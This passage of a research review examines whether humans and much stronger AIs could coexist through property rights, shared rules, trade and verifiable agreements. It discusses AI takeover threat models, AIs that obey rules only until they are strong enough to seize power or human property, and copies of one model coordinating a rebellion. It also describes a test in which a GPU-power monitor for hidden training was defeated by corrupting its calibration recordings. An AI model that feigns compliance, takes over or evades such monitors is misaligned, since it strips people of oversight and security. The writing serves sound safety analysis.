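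They would also keep war harmful to AIs. An off-switch that worked only some of the time might be enough, as might a system that could cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. AIs would lose a great deal if that happened, while humans could still grow food and run most ordinary computers. But the risk of shutdown can itself give an AI a reason to take over. An off-switch would deter an attack only if AIs believed humans would use it solely in response to an attack.

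Property rights for AIs could also speed up the displacement of humans. AIs would receive some of the income that now goes to their owners, and they could use it to bid against humans for land and energy. Salib and Goldstein think trade could instead make humans very rich, as long as humans still have something to sell.

### When to grant the rights

Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late, because nobody will know exactly when AIs reach moderate power. They suggest granting them as soon as AIs can benefit from using them. Most American states don't enforce contracts against children because children might agree to foolish bargains, and today's AIs make foolish bargains too.

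Acting early would also show that humans mean what they say. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so they would give something up by agreeing to share it, and a side that planned to attack later would have less reason to do that. In the stag hunt, humans would make their peaceful move before AIs could move.

One worry is that humans could not take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AIs did something terrifying, such as trying and failing to seize power, people would quickly unite to override the rights. This reassures humans but weakens the case for acting early, because AIs can follow the same reasoning. The easier the rights are to revoke in a panic, the less an AI should count on future years of trade. All AIs could lose their rights because of one AI's crime, so those that had kept every contract might fear being attacked over something an unrelated system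 had done.

The model leaves out this case because it treats all AIs as one player. Salib and Goldstein defend that choice by arguing that copies with the same goals may act together, and that the first highly capable system may crowd out investment in others. With many AIs and many companies, each company would lose the property it gave up, while everyone would share the benefit of peace, so few companies would give it up unless the law required all of them to. But an AI that profits from human customers would have a reason to oppose any AI that threatened to destroy those customers.

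## The view that shared rules suffice without shared values

Two traders can keep a contract without agreeing about anything except the goods and the price. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* that rules and institutions can likewise hold very different minds together, even if those minds never want the same things. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt. The patches are communities that disagree, and the stitches are conventions, norms and institutions.

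### Disagreement as the normal case

Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all arrive at the same correct beliefs and values. They think it underlies coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to give AI the goals humans would have if they "knew more, thought faster" and had matured further together. Anyone who accepts the axiom will tend to treat disagreement as a mistake, and AI safety as the task of finding the right values and building them into AI.

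Leibo and colleagues suspect that AI safety can do without the assumption that values will converge, just as geometers can replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and get a different but consistent geometry. They want to try this because many disagreements have outlasted every improvement in education and information. People still dispute whether a fair share depends on equality, need, effort or rank, yet they mostly live together in peace. Legislators who oppose each other on nearly everything still pass laws by following a common procedure.

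People obey rules they dislike for several reasons. A litigant may accept an unfavourable ruling because the process seems legitimate. Others obey because they fear force, benefit from the system or are used to it. A society can therefore work even if many of its members follow its rules without agreeing with them.

From this, Leibo and colleagues draw four principles for designing AI:

- Contextual grounding means giving an AI enough information about its situation to behave suitably. An assistant that can't tell a quiet library from a crowded casino has to be bland in both.
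- Community customization means letting communities shape the AIs they use. A comedy-writing assistant might offer a mildly offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical-support assistant.
- Continual adaptation means that an AI keeps learning from approval and disapproval. It could stop using a word that its users had come to find insulting, for example.
- Polycentric governance means rule by many overlapping centres of decision instead of one. A model's maker might set basic safety limits, app developers might set the manners for their own products, and regulators might set legal bounds on both.

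These principles mostly concern AI products that serve human communities. An AI with goals of its own is also a party to the disagreement, and customising it for its users doesn't settle what it may claim from them. Leibo and colleagues treat AIs that seek power much like human groups that do. They doubt that engineers can remove the drive for power from every AI, so they would rather build institutions that stop anyone from gaining too much of it.

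Their model for such institutions is the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, which Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. The debate over shared resources had been between private ownership and state control. Ostrom studied how people used such resources, including farmers who shared irrigation systems, and found that some communities governed themselves successfully. She and a co-author also showed that property rights can be split up, so that someone may use land but not sell it. Different kinds of mind could perhaps hold different rights over the same land or power grid.

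Ostrom's cases are good evidence that people don't always need a central ruler. They are weaker evidence about unlike minds, because farmers who share a canal have similar needs, expect to remain neighbours and can often see who is taking too much water.

### Truce or consensus

The philosopher John Rawls agreed that free people will always disagree about the meaning and purpose of life, and that only oppression could end the disagreement. He also shared Kant's view that a world state would either be an oppressive autocracy or be constantly troubled by civil war. But he didn't think self-interested acceptance of common rules was enough. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he distinguished two ways people who disagree can live under the same rules.

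A modus vivendi resembles a treaty that hostile states keep only while neither would gain by breaking it. Rawls's example is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have ended toleration.

In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the rules for its own moral reasons. Rawls imagined a society of religious believers whose faith teaches toleration, followers of Kant or Mill who value autonomy or individuality, and people who think that fair political cooperation normally outweighs other values. Each group would go on supporting the rules even if it became strong enough to overturn them. Rawls thought that only this kind of agreement is stable, because it doesn't depend on the balance of power.

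Some of the motives that Leibo and colleagues list fail this test. Fear of force disappears when the fearful side becomes the stronger one, and profit may disappear too. Habit might last somewhat longer. Belief that the rules are legitimate could survive, but that belief is close to a shared political value. Leibo and colleagues accept that plural societies often rely on widely held procedural norms and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. The most defensible form of their view is therefore that minds can disagree about nearly everything if they share a few political values.

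Even a few shared values may be hard to find. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* argues against Rawls that people who reason freely will disagree about most political questions as well as about how to live, so their consensus will cover only a few very abstract political questions. For instance, humans and AIs might agree that nobody should kill but disagree about whether deleting one of an AI's thousand copies is killing.

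Rawls thought a truce could grow into a consensus over generations. Toleration after the Reformation, for example, began as a reluctant alternative to endless civil war. Most people hold their wider beliefs loosely, so they can come to value rules that work well and later adjust any beliefs that conflict with them. An AI that pursues one precisely defined objective would lack this flexibility. Rawls had a similar worry about utilitarians, who aim to maximise total or average welfare, because suppressing some people's liberties might be the best way to maximise it.

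Basu (2021) argues in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* that even a purely self-interested truce can survive changes of power. Selfish citizens who win an election have a reason to hold the next one, because they expect to gain from democracy over their lifetimes and because other citizens would unite against an attempt to abolish it. The citizens accepted the rules knowing that power would change hands, whereas states that sign a treaty gain and lose power in ways its terms don't cover.

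The rise of AI looks more like the treaty, because AIs that become stronger through better chips or designs don't get that strength from a constitution. Basu's argument would apply to them only if the agreement also regulated how fast their power could grow, which is similar to Chadefaux's remedy of bargaining over power itself.

### Punishment without police

Hobbes wanted one ruler to both define wrongs and punish them. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) separate these tasks. They ask how law can exist where no government enforces it, as in medieval Iceland or Gold Rush California, and answer with a model of two buyers who pay a seller in advance.

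Suppose a seller has two buyers. Each pays 100, each delivery costs the seller 60, and the seller values next period's profit at 0.9 times this period's. The seller saves 60 by cheating one buyer. If only that buyer refuses to buy in the next period, the seller loses 0.9 × 40 = 36, so cheating is profitable. If both refuse, it loses 72, and cheating isn't profitable. To deter cheating, both buyers therefore have to punish the seller, even though it has wronged only one of them.

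The other buyer can have a selfish reason to join the boycott. Suppose the goods are worth 150 to each buyer, the seller has a chance to cheat each buyer in 10% of periods, and the buyers also discount the future by a factor of 0.9 per period. Without protection, trade is worth 0.9 × 150 − 100 = 35 a period to a buyer. With full protection, it is worth 50. Joining the boycott costs 35 once and adds 15 to every later period, a discounted total of 135. The buyer gains because the seller learns to expect the same response next time.

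For this to work, the buyers have to agree on which acts to punish. That is difficult because each has a private sense of what counts as a wrong. Delivery in ten days may suit most buyers but ruin a manufacturer that keeps no stock. Hadfield and Weingast propose a third party, such as a court, a guild or a council of village elders, that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not and needs no force of its own.

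Its classification doesn't have to match anyone's private view exactly. With the numbers above, joining is worthwhile for the second buyer if the public rules cover at least 26% of the acts that would make it feel cheated. The buyer that starts the boycott gives up two periods of trade, so it needs the rules to cover about 55%, even if it is certain that the other will join. This is probably the best theoretical support for peace without shared values. Common rules could serve kinds of minds with different ideas of injury if the rules covered enough of what each kind cared about.

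Hadfield and Weingast use the model to explain why legal rules tend to be general, public and stable, and why judges should be neutral and open to new arguments. The rules also have to give one clear answer in each case, which helps explain why complex legal systems usually have a single supreme court. This is a problem for polycentric governance, because if two authorities gave opposite verdicts on the same act, some people might join the boycott while others didn't. One way to combine the two ideas is to let many parties punish but give each type of dispute one final judge.

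The model also implies that the rules don't have to protect a third buyer if two are enough to deter the seller. Hadfield and Weingast's example is a society in which the two necessary buyers belong to an elite and the third is a peasant. If AIs could punish each other effectively without human help, nothing in the model would require their rules to protect humans.

### How much values could help

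Persistent disagreement doesn't refute the Axiom of Rational Convergence, because the axiom concerns ideal conditions that nobody has experienced. *Pluralism* (Yumatle, 2015) describes how philosophers disagree about what cultural diversity shows. Alan Gewirth and Chandran Kukathas think it is compatible with universal moral truth, while Gilbert Harman and David Wong think it supports relativism. Leibo and colleagues claim only that the axiom is doubtful and optional, not that it is false.

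If ideal reasoning led all minds to the same values, conflicts of value between humans and AIs should shrink as both reasoned better, and rules would matter most in the meantime. But convergence among humans alone would not be enough, because an AI could follow every step of a human moral argument and remain unmoved by the conclusion. Isaiah Berlin thought that human values conflict irreducibly, but he still believed that people can understand each other's values because they share the experience of being a person. Humans and minds without that experience might not understand each other's values.

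Engineers may not need to make AIs' values converge with human values if they can make them compatible. In the boycott example, the seller saves 60 by cheating and loses 72 if the buyers find out, so the buyers have to catch more than about 83% of breaches to deter cheating. If the seller disliked cheating enough to give up 30 to avoid it, they would have to catch only about 42%. Rules and values therefore complement each other, and an AI with somewhat better values needs somewhat less monitoring.

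Minds with identical values would still need rules. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a financial market in which all the agents have the same goal, to maximise their own profit, and are therefore competitors. Even minds that shared a generous goal would need conventions such as which side of the road to drive on.

Leibo and colleagues also worry that searching for the one right set of values will become coercive, since it tends to dismiss anyone who doesn't fit the chosen model. This is a good objection to imposing a complete morality on everyone, but it is less persuasive against giving AIs a few dispositions, such as honesty, that people with very different moralities would welcome.

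### Minds that humans can copy, reset or hide

A norm is more than a written rule. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines conventions as patterns of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and sanctions as signals that encourage or discourage a change in behaviour. Sanctions range from prison to a frown or gossip, according to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026). A sanction deters only if somebody notices the breach, the penalty reaches the offender, and the offender cares about it.

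Secrecy makes breaches harder to notice. A company could run an agent on its own computers, where outsiders might see only the results. Large operations are harder to hide, since they need a lot of chips and electricity, but a small fraud or act of sabotage may leave little trace.

An AI that can be copied is harder to penalise. Refusing to deal with one copy achieves little if another can trade under a new name, so the penalty has to reach something the copies share, such as a bank account or a supply of computing power. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* therefore proposes giving each agent a stable identity, through registration or cryptography. It cites maritime law as a precedent, because a court can seize and sell a ship whose owner is out of reach. A court might likewise seize the funds of an ownerless AI that pays for its own servers, or "arrest" its software. Arresting software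 might be less effective than arresting a ship, though, because the AI could have copies running elsewhere.

Resetting an agent affects whether it cares about penalties. If an agent cares only about its own future and its operator will erase its memory tonight, a boycott cannot deter it, because it has no next period in which to lose profit. It also will not remember any disapproval it received today.

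A reset need not erase good habits, however. Leibo and colleagues think that people mostly follow norms automatically, in effect asking what a person like them does in a situation like this. In their account, which models the human mind on a large language model, explicit norms work through the immediate context, while unspoken ones are stored in long-term memory. If AI agents are similar, clearing a conversation would remove what an agent had learned from it but leave the habits it learned in training. Penalties would then have to influence the company that trains the agent.

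This gives some reason to hope that today's language models will follow many human norms without fearing a penalty. Experiments with groups of AI agents can partly test this. But the theory assumes minds that have already absorbed a human culture, and it explains little about how they did so. An AI that learned mainly from rewards for getting results, or from many generations of other AIs, might lack the relevant habits. Lee and colleagues also warn that agents may use their autonomy to get around rules and penalties.

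Different kinds of minds may also disagree about whether someone broke a rule. Leibo and colleagues regard standards of evidence as norms too, and don't assume that these standards will converge. Some communities trust repeated experiments, while others trust sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. Yet the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model have to reach the same verdict, and Rawls considered agreement on justice worthless without agreed rules for assessing evidence. Minds that share rules therefore need to agree at least on how to establish who did what. Tamper-proof digital records could help, if every side trusted them.

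### Whether compliance would outlast a power shift

Suppose AIs obeyed every rule for ten years while humans could still shut them down. AIs that respected the rules and AIs that were waiting until they were stronger could both produce that record. Rawls's test is whether a group supports the rules after it becomes dominant, and by the time anyone can observe that, it may be too late to respond.

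Leibo and colleagues consider AIs powerful enough to manipulate or ignore human feedback. They propose designing decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. They don't explain how this would work, and Hadfield and Weingast's model suggests that it would be difficult, because a boycott grows weaker as its target comes to need the boycotters less. If the seller found other customers for half the goods that the two buyers refused, a full boycott would reduce its profit by 36 instead of 72, and cheating would be profitable again.

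Human societies offer a partial counterexample, because in many countries armed soldiers obey civilian courts that have no army. Basu's account of democracy suggests one reason. A soldier who considers rebelling has to worry that too few others will join for the rebellion to succeed. Copies of a single AI model may not face this problem, because if they all reason alike, each can expect the others to rebel whenever it would.

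## Whether much weaker minds keep a secure place

A boycott or a lawsuit works only if it can hurt its target. Views on peace among different minds therefore differ on what happens when one kind becomes far weaker than the rest. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment, but not justice. They would keep their possessions only by human permission, and human kindness would be their only protection.

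Hume believed that people have rules of justice because the rules are useful. Property lets people of roughly equal power live together when goods are scarce but not desperately so. Property would be pointless if goods were unlimited, and people abandon it in a famine or a shipwreck. The strong would likewise gain nothing by restraining themselves towards creatures that could never harm them.

Hume's examples are less reassuring than his talk of gentle treatment. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans stood in this position toward them, and that Europeans then threw off humanity as well as justice. Men in many nations had also denied women all property. Hume thought men were strong enough to keep this up, but that women could usually break the men's alliance by winning over individual men. So a weaker group may gain rights if its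 members have allies among the strong.

Modern law also protects some people who can't resist at all. A newborn can own a house because adults will enforce the baby's title to it. But babies have relatives who love them, and every adult was once a baby. Humans could not count on either advantage with AIs.

### What a weak side has to bargain with

Bargaining theory largely supports Hume's view. In peace, the weaker side can keep at most its expected winnings from a war plus what the war would cost the stronger side. Suppose a stronger side, A, and a weaker side, B, dispute a pot worth 100. If A would win a war with probability 0.95 and the war would cost A 10, B can keep up to 15. If A's chance rises to 0.99 and its cost falls to 1, B can keep at most 2. Goldstein expects both changes to happen together, because war costs the stronger side less as the gap in power widens.

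B can keep something even if it has no chance of winning. If A were certain to win but would lose 10 by fighting, B could keep up to 10. B's ability to harm A protects it, which is Hume's point about resentment.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to an AI that wants to preserve itself. Such an AI might make a useful deal with humans, but would probably keep it only until it could take over. Likewise, two nuclear-armed countries can have a stable peace because each could destroy the other, but the peace is no longer stable if one of them finds a way to win with near certainty.

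Bengio and colleagues also doubt that humans would be useful enough to AI to be safe. A predator would starve if it hunted all its prey to extinction, but they compare AI to an invasive species that takes over a native species' niche, because companies design AI to do what humans do. They conclude that people should either not build superintelligent agents or find a way to make them safe first.

Extreme weakness removes one motive for attack, since an AI would have nothing to fear from humans who couldn't shut it down. But the AI might still take the land and energy that humans use. Bengio and colleagues point out that humans are driving many species to extinction without intending to.

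### Trade that doesn't support the weaker side

A stronger side has less reason to attack if it would lose a useful trading partner. The theory of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 units of X or 1,000 units of Y, while a human can make 1 X or 2 Y. The AI gives up 10 Y for each X it makes, while the human gives up only 2. Both therefore gain if the AI buys X from the human at any price between 2 and 10 Y. At a price of 6 Y, the human earns 6 Y an hour instead of 2, and the AI gets each X for 6 Y instead of giving up 10 Y to make it.

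The human can't earn more than 10 Y an hour, because at a higher price the AI would make its own X. If the human must earn 12 Y an hour to pay for food, shelter and other necessities, trade still benefits both sides, but the human can't live on it.

This limit on the wage depends on how quickly the AI could do the same work. The AI takes 36 seconds to make one X, and could make 10 Y in that time. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) similarly concludes that wages across a whole economy approach the value of the computing resources needed to replace the worker. Some inessential work may still be left to humans.

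Those resources are shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that pace applied to somebody's job, the computing needed to replace an hour of their work might cost $26 today and $2 in a year. Physical work may not follow the same trend, since it also requires robots.

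The price of necessities matters as much as the wage. In the example, someone who needed only 1.5 Y an hour could have lived without trade by making 2 Y. The arrival of the AIs would threaten that person if the AIs bid up the price of land until the same necessities cost 12 Y an hour.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how this could happen, using a standard model of an economy:

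output = *A* × *L*<sup>*a*</sup> × *K*<sup>*b*</sup> × *W*<sup>*c*</sup>

*A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (human and AI), *K* is capital such as factories, and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and that AIs multiply both labour and capital by a thousand while land stays fixed. Wages then fall by half and land rents rise about 500-fold, so an hour's wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Doubling *A* would restore wages, but not the amount of land they can rent, because rents would double too.

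General improvements in technology do not fix this, because in the model they raise wages and rents by the same proportion. People would need technology that grows much more food per acre, or grows it without farmland. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. AIs would remove that floor if they could do the same work with less energy than a human body needs.

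Epoch AI guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. These are rough judgements, and faster innovation could keep wages high for a long time.

Low wages need not mean poverty for people who own assets. A rise in rents that ruins a tenant, for example, makes a landowner rich. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people also earn income from investments. Their company, Mechanize, has a commercial interest in automating work. Their argument is sound for anyone who owns enough income-earning assets and can keep them, but many people own almost none.

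### Ants and horses

People who doubt that a superintelligent AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI, thinks this is because humans and ants can't communicate. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of food a day. Humans can't force ants to do this work, and they can't tell them what to do or promise them payment either. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so this obstacle to trade would not apply.

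Even very unskilled creatures could sell something if they could communicate. Grace suggests that people would happily put out a plate of honey for ants that agreed to leave the house. But people would make this trade only because killing ants takes some effort. An AI that could remove humans with almost no effort would offer them almost nothing to move.

Horses are a more worrying comparison, because they show that being able to communicate and trade doesn't guarantee that anyone's work stays valuable. People could communicate with horses well enough to work with them, and fed them in return. Then cars replaced them, and most horses "could not afford subsistence wages", as the economist Robin Hanson put it in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Grace accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us.

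Horses also owned nothing. Hanson thinks that modest savings today could support many descendants, provided that their property stays secure.

### Losing out without noticing

Even where trade continues, the stronger side may take most of the gains. In the example of X and Y, a clever AI could push the price from 6 down towards 2, and the human would still be slightly better off trading.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested something similar with real goods. For one week, AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Each agent had $100 to spend, and nobody could intervene once trading began. In the market whose deals people carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the most capable models. Those agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

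In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus as their bargaining agent. The average price was about $20. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

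People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair, they rated the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The participants were colleagues and volunteers trading small items, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the losses would be in a hostile market. The two models were also much closer in ability than the humans and creatures in Hume's example. But the result makes a gradual loss through trade more plausible, because people who don't know they are getting worse terms won't complain or look for a better agent. The agents could only buy and sell, so the experiment didn't test whether strong agents would simply take what they wanted.

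### Whether the strong would respect weak owners

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether the robots obey a law acceptable to both. He compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and safety from theft, and don't much care what the locals believe. He thought that if robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, humans could live comfortably on their property for a very long time.

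In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi explains why AIs might keep such a law. Salib and Goldstein rely on AIs wanting to trade with humans, but Assadi's argument is meant to work even when human labour is worthless. He treats secure property as a focal point. If AIs seized everything humans owned, each AI would have to worry about being next, and fear of theft would discourage work and investment. The other 49 American states could easily take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about a trillion dollars. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards.

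How much this would deter AIs depends partly on how much humans own. Suppose humans own a tenth of the world's wealth, and AIs could seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI would become about 11% richer. If the seizure also created a 10% chance that an AI would later lose everything in the same way, that AI would gain nothing on average. In general, seizure pays only if that chance is smaller than humans' share of all wealth. A chance just over 1% would be enough to deter seizure if humans owned 1%, but it would have to exceed 90% if they owned 90%.

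Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They argue that it is easy to predict the humans would take over, even though nobody can say when or how. The calculation above supports their prediction, because the mice own most of the city. It supports the prediction less if the mice own only 1%, and humans might live well on 1% of a vast economy.

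Their other objection is stronger. Someone who watches a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. If AIs saw robbing humans the same way, it would not make them fear for their own property, and they could take even a very small human share without risk. AIs might also be able to check whether other AIs were trustworthy by inspecting their minds, without looking at how they treated humans.

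Assadi accepts that property could instead be held only by AIs, or only by minds that are exceptionally good at acting together. But he doubts that AIs will coordinate perfectly, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and an AI that several parties built to enforce a treaty could contain a hidden flaw. He also expects AIs to vary widely in ability and to work alongside humans in organisations, which would make it harder for all AIs to unite against all humans. Amazon doesn't take the stock of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better organised than he is.

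There is some historical support for both sides. Some royal houses in India that were older than British rule kept their lands until 1948. But the United States drove the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s despite its treaties with them. Assadi argues that this hurt Americans, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers. Yet white farmers kept buying and selling land without much fear of losing their own. American courts also enforced contracts among white people for generations while the law treated enslaved people as property.

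These cases suggest that the law protects a weak group when the strong see that group's treatment as a precedent for how they could be treated. Taking Alaska's wealth would alarm people in Wyoming, since both are ordinary American states. The removal of the Cherokees didn't alarm white farmers, because the farmers didn't see the Cherokees as belonging to the same category as themselves. The safety of human property may therefore depend less on how much AIs value property than on whether they put humans in the same legal category as themselves.

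This supports Hanson's advice in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that humans and robots live intermingled and use the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible. Many alliances would then include members of both groups, as in Hume's account of how women gained rights. Laws that deny AIs all property would draw a sharp line between the two groups, and AIs could later use the same line against humans.

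The speed of change matters too. Assadi's clearest example of profitable total seizure is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where Europeans suddenly met a people with far simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks AIs that develop gradually inside human institutions are much less likely to treat humans this way. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at only 5–10%. If he is wrong, a single AI might come to dominate and would not have to consider other owners.

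AIs could also take property legally, so secure title would not protect humans much unless they had some influence over the law. For example, AIs that controlled the legislature could pass a heavy land tax that applied equally to everyone but ruined humans, who need land for food and homes.

### Kindness from the strong

Stronger minds might also protect weaker ones out of concern for them. This protection doesn't depend on humans being useful, dangerous or rich, and it could be cheap. If the economy grew a thousandfold, giving humanity twice its present income would take 0.2% of it. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might pay that, although an indifferent one would not.

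Caring about someone is different from respecting their choices. Yudkowsky and Soares note that humans protect pets and some ecosystems, but do so according to human tastes. A loving owner still decides where a dog lives and whether it has puppies. Humans in the dog's position might be safe and comfortable, but they would have no more control over their future than Hume's creatures.

Kindness may also be hard to preserve. Competition could favour AIs that devote no resources to others, as Hendrycks fears, and retraining could remove a particular model's kindness. In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi suggests that property rights could help. If AIs could demand wages, companies would profit only from AIs that chose to give some of the money back, so companies would have a commercial reason to build AIs that care about people. But an AI could care about repaying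 its maker and still be indifferent to everyone else.

### Evidence that would separate the protections

Researchers could give strong AI agents in a simulated economy the power to take a weaker agent's goods without penalty. If only trade protects the weak, the strong should start taking the goods once the weaker agent has nothing useful to sell. If the strong respect its property only to keep their own secure, they should leave the goods alone when other strong agents are watching, but take them when nobody can find out. Agents that care about the weaker one should leave its goods alone even then.

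A similar test could help settle the dispute between Assadi and Yudkowsky and Soares. After a strong agent robs a weaker one that is visibly different in kind, researchers could check whether the other strong agents trade less with the thief. Assadi's argument implies that they would. If they shunned an agent only for robbing one of their own kind, the comparison with the farmer and the hen would look right. Current AI agents might recognise such a test, or copy the morals in their training data, so good behaviour would be weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

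Historians could look for conquered peoples who lost both their military strength and their usefulness but kept their property. The Indian royal houses may not be such a case, since the British relied on many Indian princes as allies. If every group that kept its land was useful or dangerous to its conquerors, property rights alone probably gave these groups little protection.

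## Whether unlike minds can agree on terms and keep them

Trade, secure property and peace depend on agreements. The sides may never settle on terms, or one of them may later break them. Even when a bargaining range exists, the sides have to choose one deal within it.

### Fair rules that clash

Economists have proposed rules for choosing a single deal, including two of the best known, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions. Both measure how much each side gains over what it would get if talks failed, in units of utility, a number for how much a side values an outcome. Nash's rule picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

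Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they disagree. A's utility is the number of units it gets. B's utility is the square root of the number it gets, so each extra unit adds less to B's utility than the one before. Let *x* be the number of units A gets.

- Nash's rule maximises *x* × √(100 − *x*), which gives A about 66.7 and B about 33.3.
- The most A could hope for is a utility of 100, and the most B could hope for is √100 = 10. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore sets *x*/100 equal to √(100 − *x*)/10, which gives A about 61.8 and B about 38.2.

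If A insists on the first rule and B on the second, their claims add up to about 104.9, so no deal is possible. Yet each can defend its claim as fair. A can point out that moving from its proposal to B's would cut A's utility by 7.3% and raise B's by only 7.0%. B can answer that A's proposal gives A 67% of its best possible outcome but B only 58% of its own.

Both rules also require each side to know what the other wants. B gets less than half under either rule because extra units matter less to it. If B could convince A that it valued every unit equally, both rules would give it 50, so B has a reason to misrepresent its preferences. A would find it hard to check the preferences of an unfamiliar kind of mind. An even split would avoid this problem, but only if both sides count units the same way, and humans and AIs might not agree on how much farmland equals a data centre.

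### Collateral and outside enforcement

Once the sides have agreed on terms, the simplest way to make a promise credible is to pledge something valuable. If A would gain 20 by breaking the deal, it could put down a deposit of 30 that it would forfeit for cheating. Cheating would then leave A 10 worse off. If B would notice only half of all breaches, the deposit would have to be more than 40 to deter A.

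But somebody has to hold the deposit. If B holds it, B can invent a breach and keep the deposit. If A could recover it by winning a war, it would not deter A from starting one. The deposit also has to be something A would miss. Medieval rulers sent relatives to each other as hostages, but an AI that left a copy of itself with humans would lose little if it had other copies elsewhere. Money or computing power would make a better deposit.

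Outside enforcement avoids some of these problems. In Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues' *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), each AI agent proposes its own next action, sees what the others propose, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, each must do what it proposed; otherwise, all are free to act as they like. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, because no agent has to bind itself alone. Agents that learned under these rules earned more than agents using several rival methods.

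In those experiments, however, the simulated environment enforced every promise, so cheating was impossible. A real enforcer would have to detect breaches and be strong enough to punish them. A court can do this for a sale but, as Salib and Goldstein argue, not for a peace treaty.

### Inspection

Arms inspectors have usually looked for physical evidence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside and differed in its warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on measurements that experts from any country can check. Nobody has a comparable measurement of whether an AI system will cause harm.

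Limits on large-scale AI training are easier to verify, since training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six sources of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They think a state could probably evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. The other methods are closer to ready, but whistleblowing and interviews depend on people who know what a data centre is doing, and a data centre run by AI agents might have very few such people.

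In November 2026, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported a test of whether a sensor could detect AI training hidden among permitted work. Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering prompts. A program then flagged any current that looked different. It detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

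But whoever operates the chip could corrupt the original recording. When Kimpson slipped about 90 seconds of training into the half-hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the program missed every trace of one kind of hidden training. It still raised no alarms on permitted work and caught undisguised training, so an inspector who ran only those two tests would have thought it was working. Kimpson used a small AI model and didn't test an operator who adapted to the detector. A much more capable AI would presumably look for this kind of weakness.

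### Chips that prove what they run

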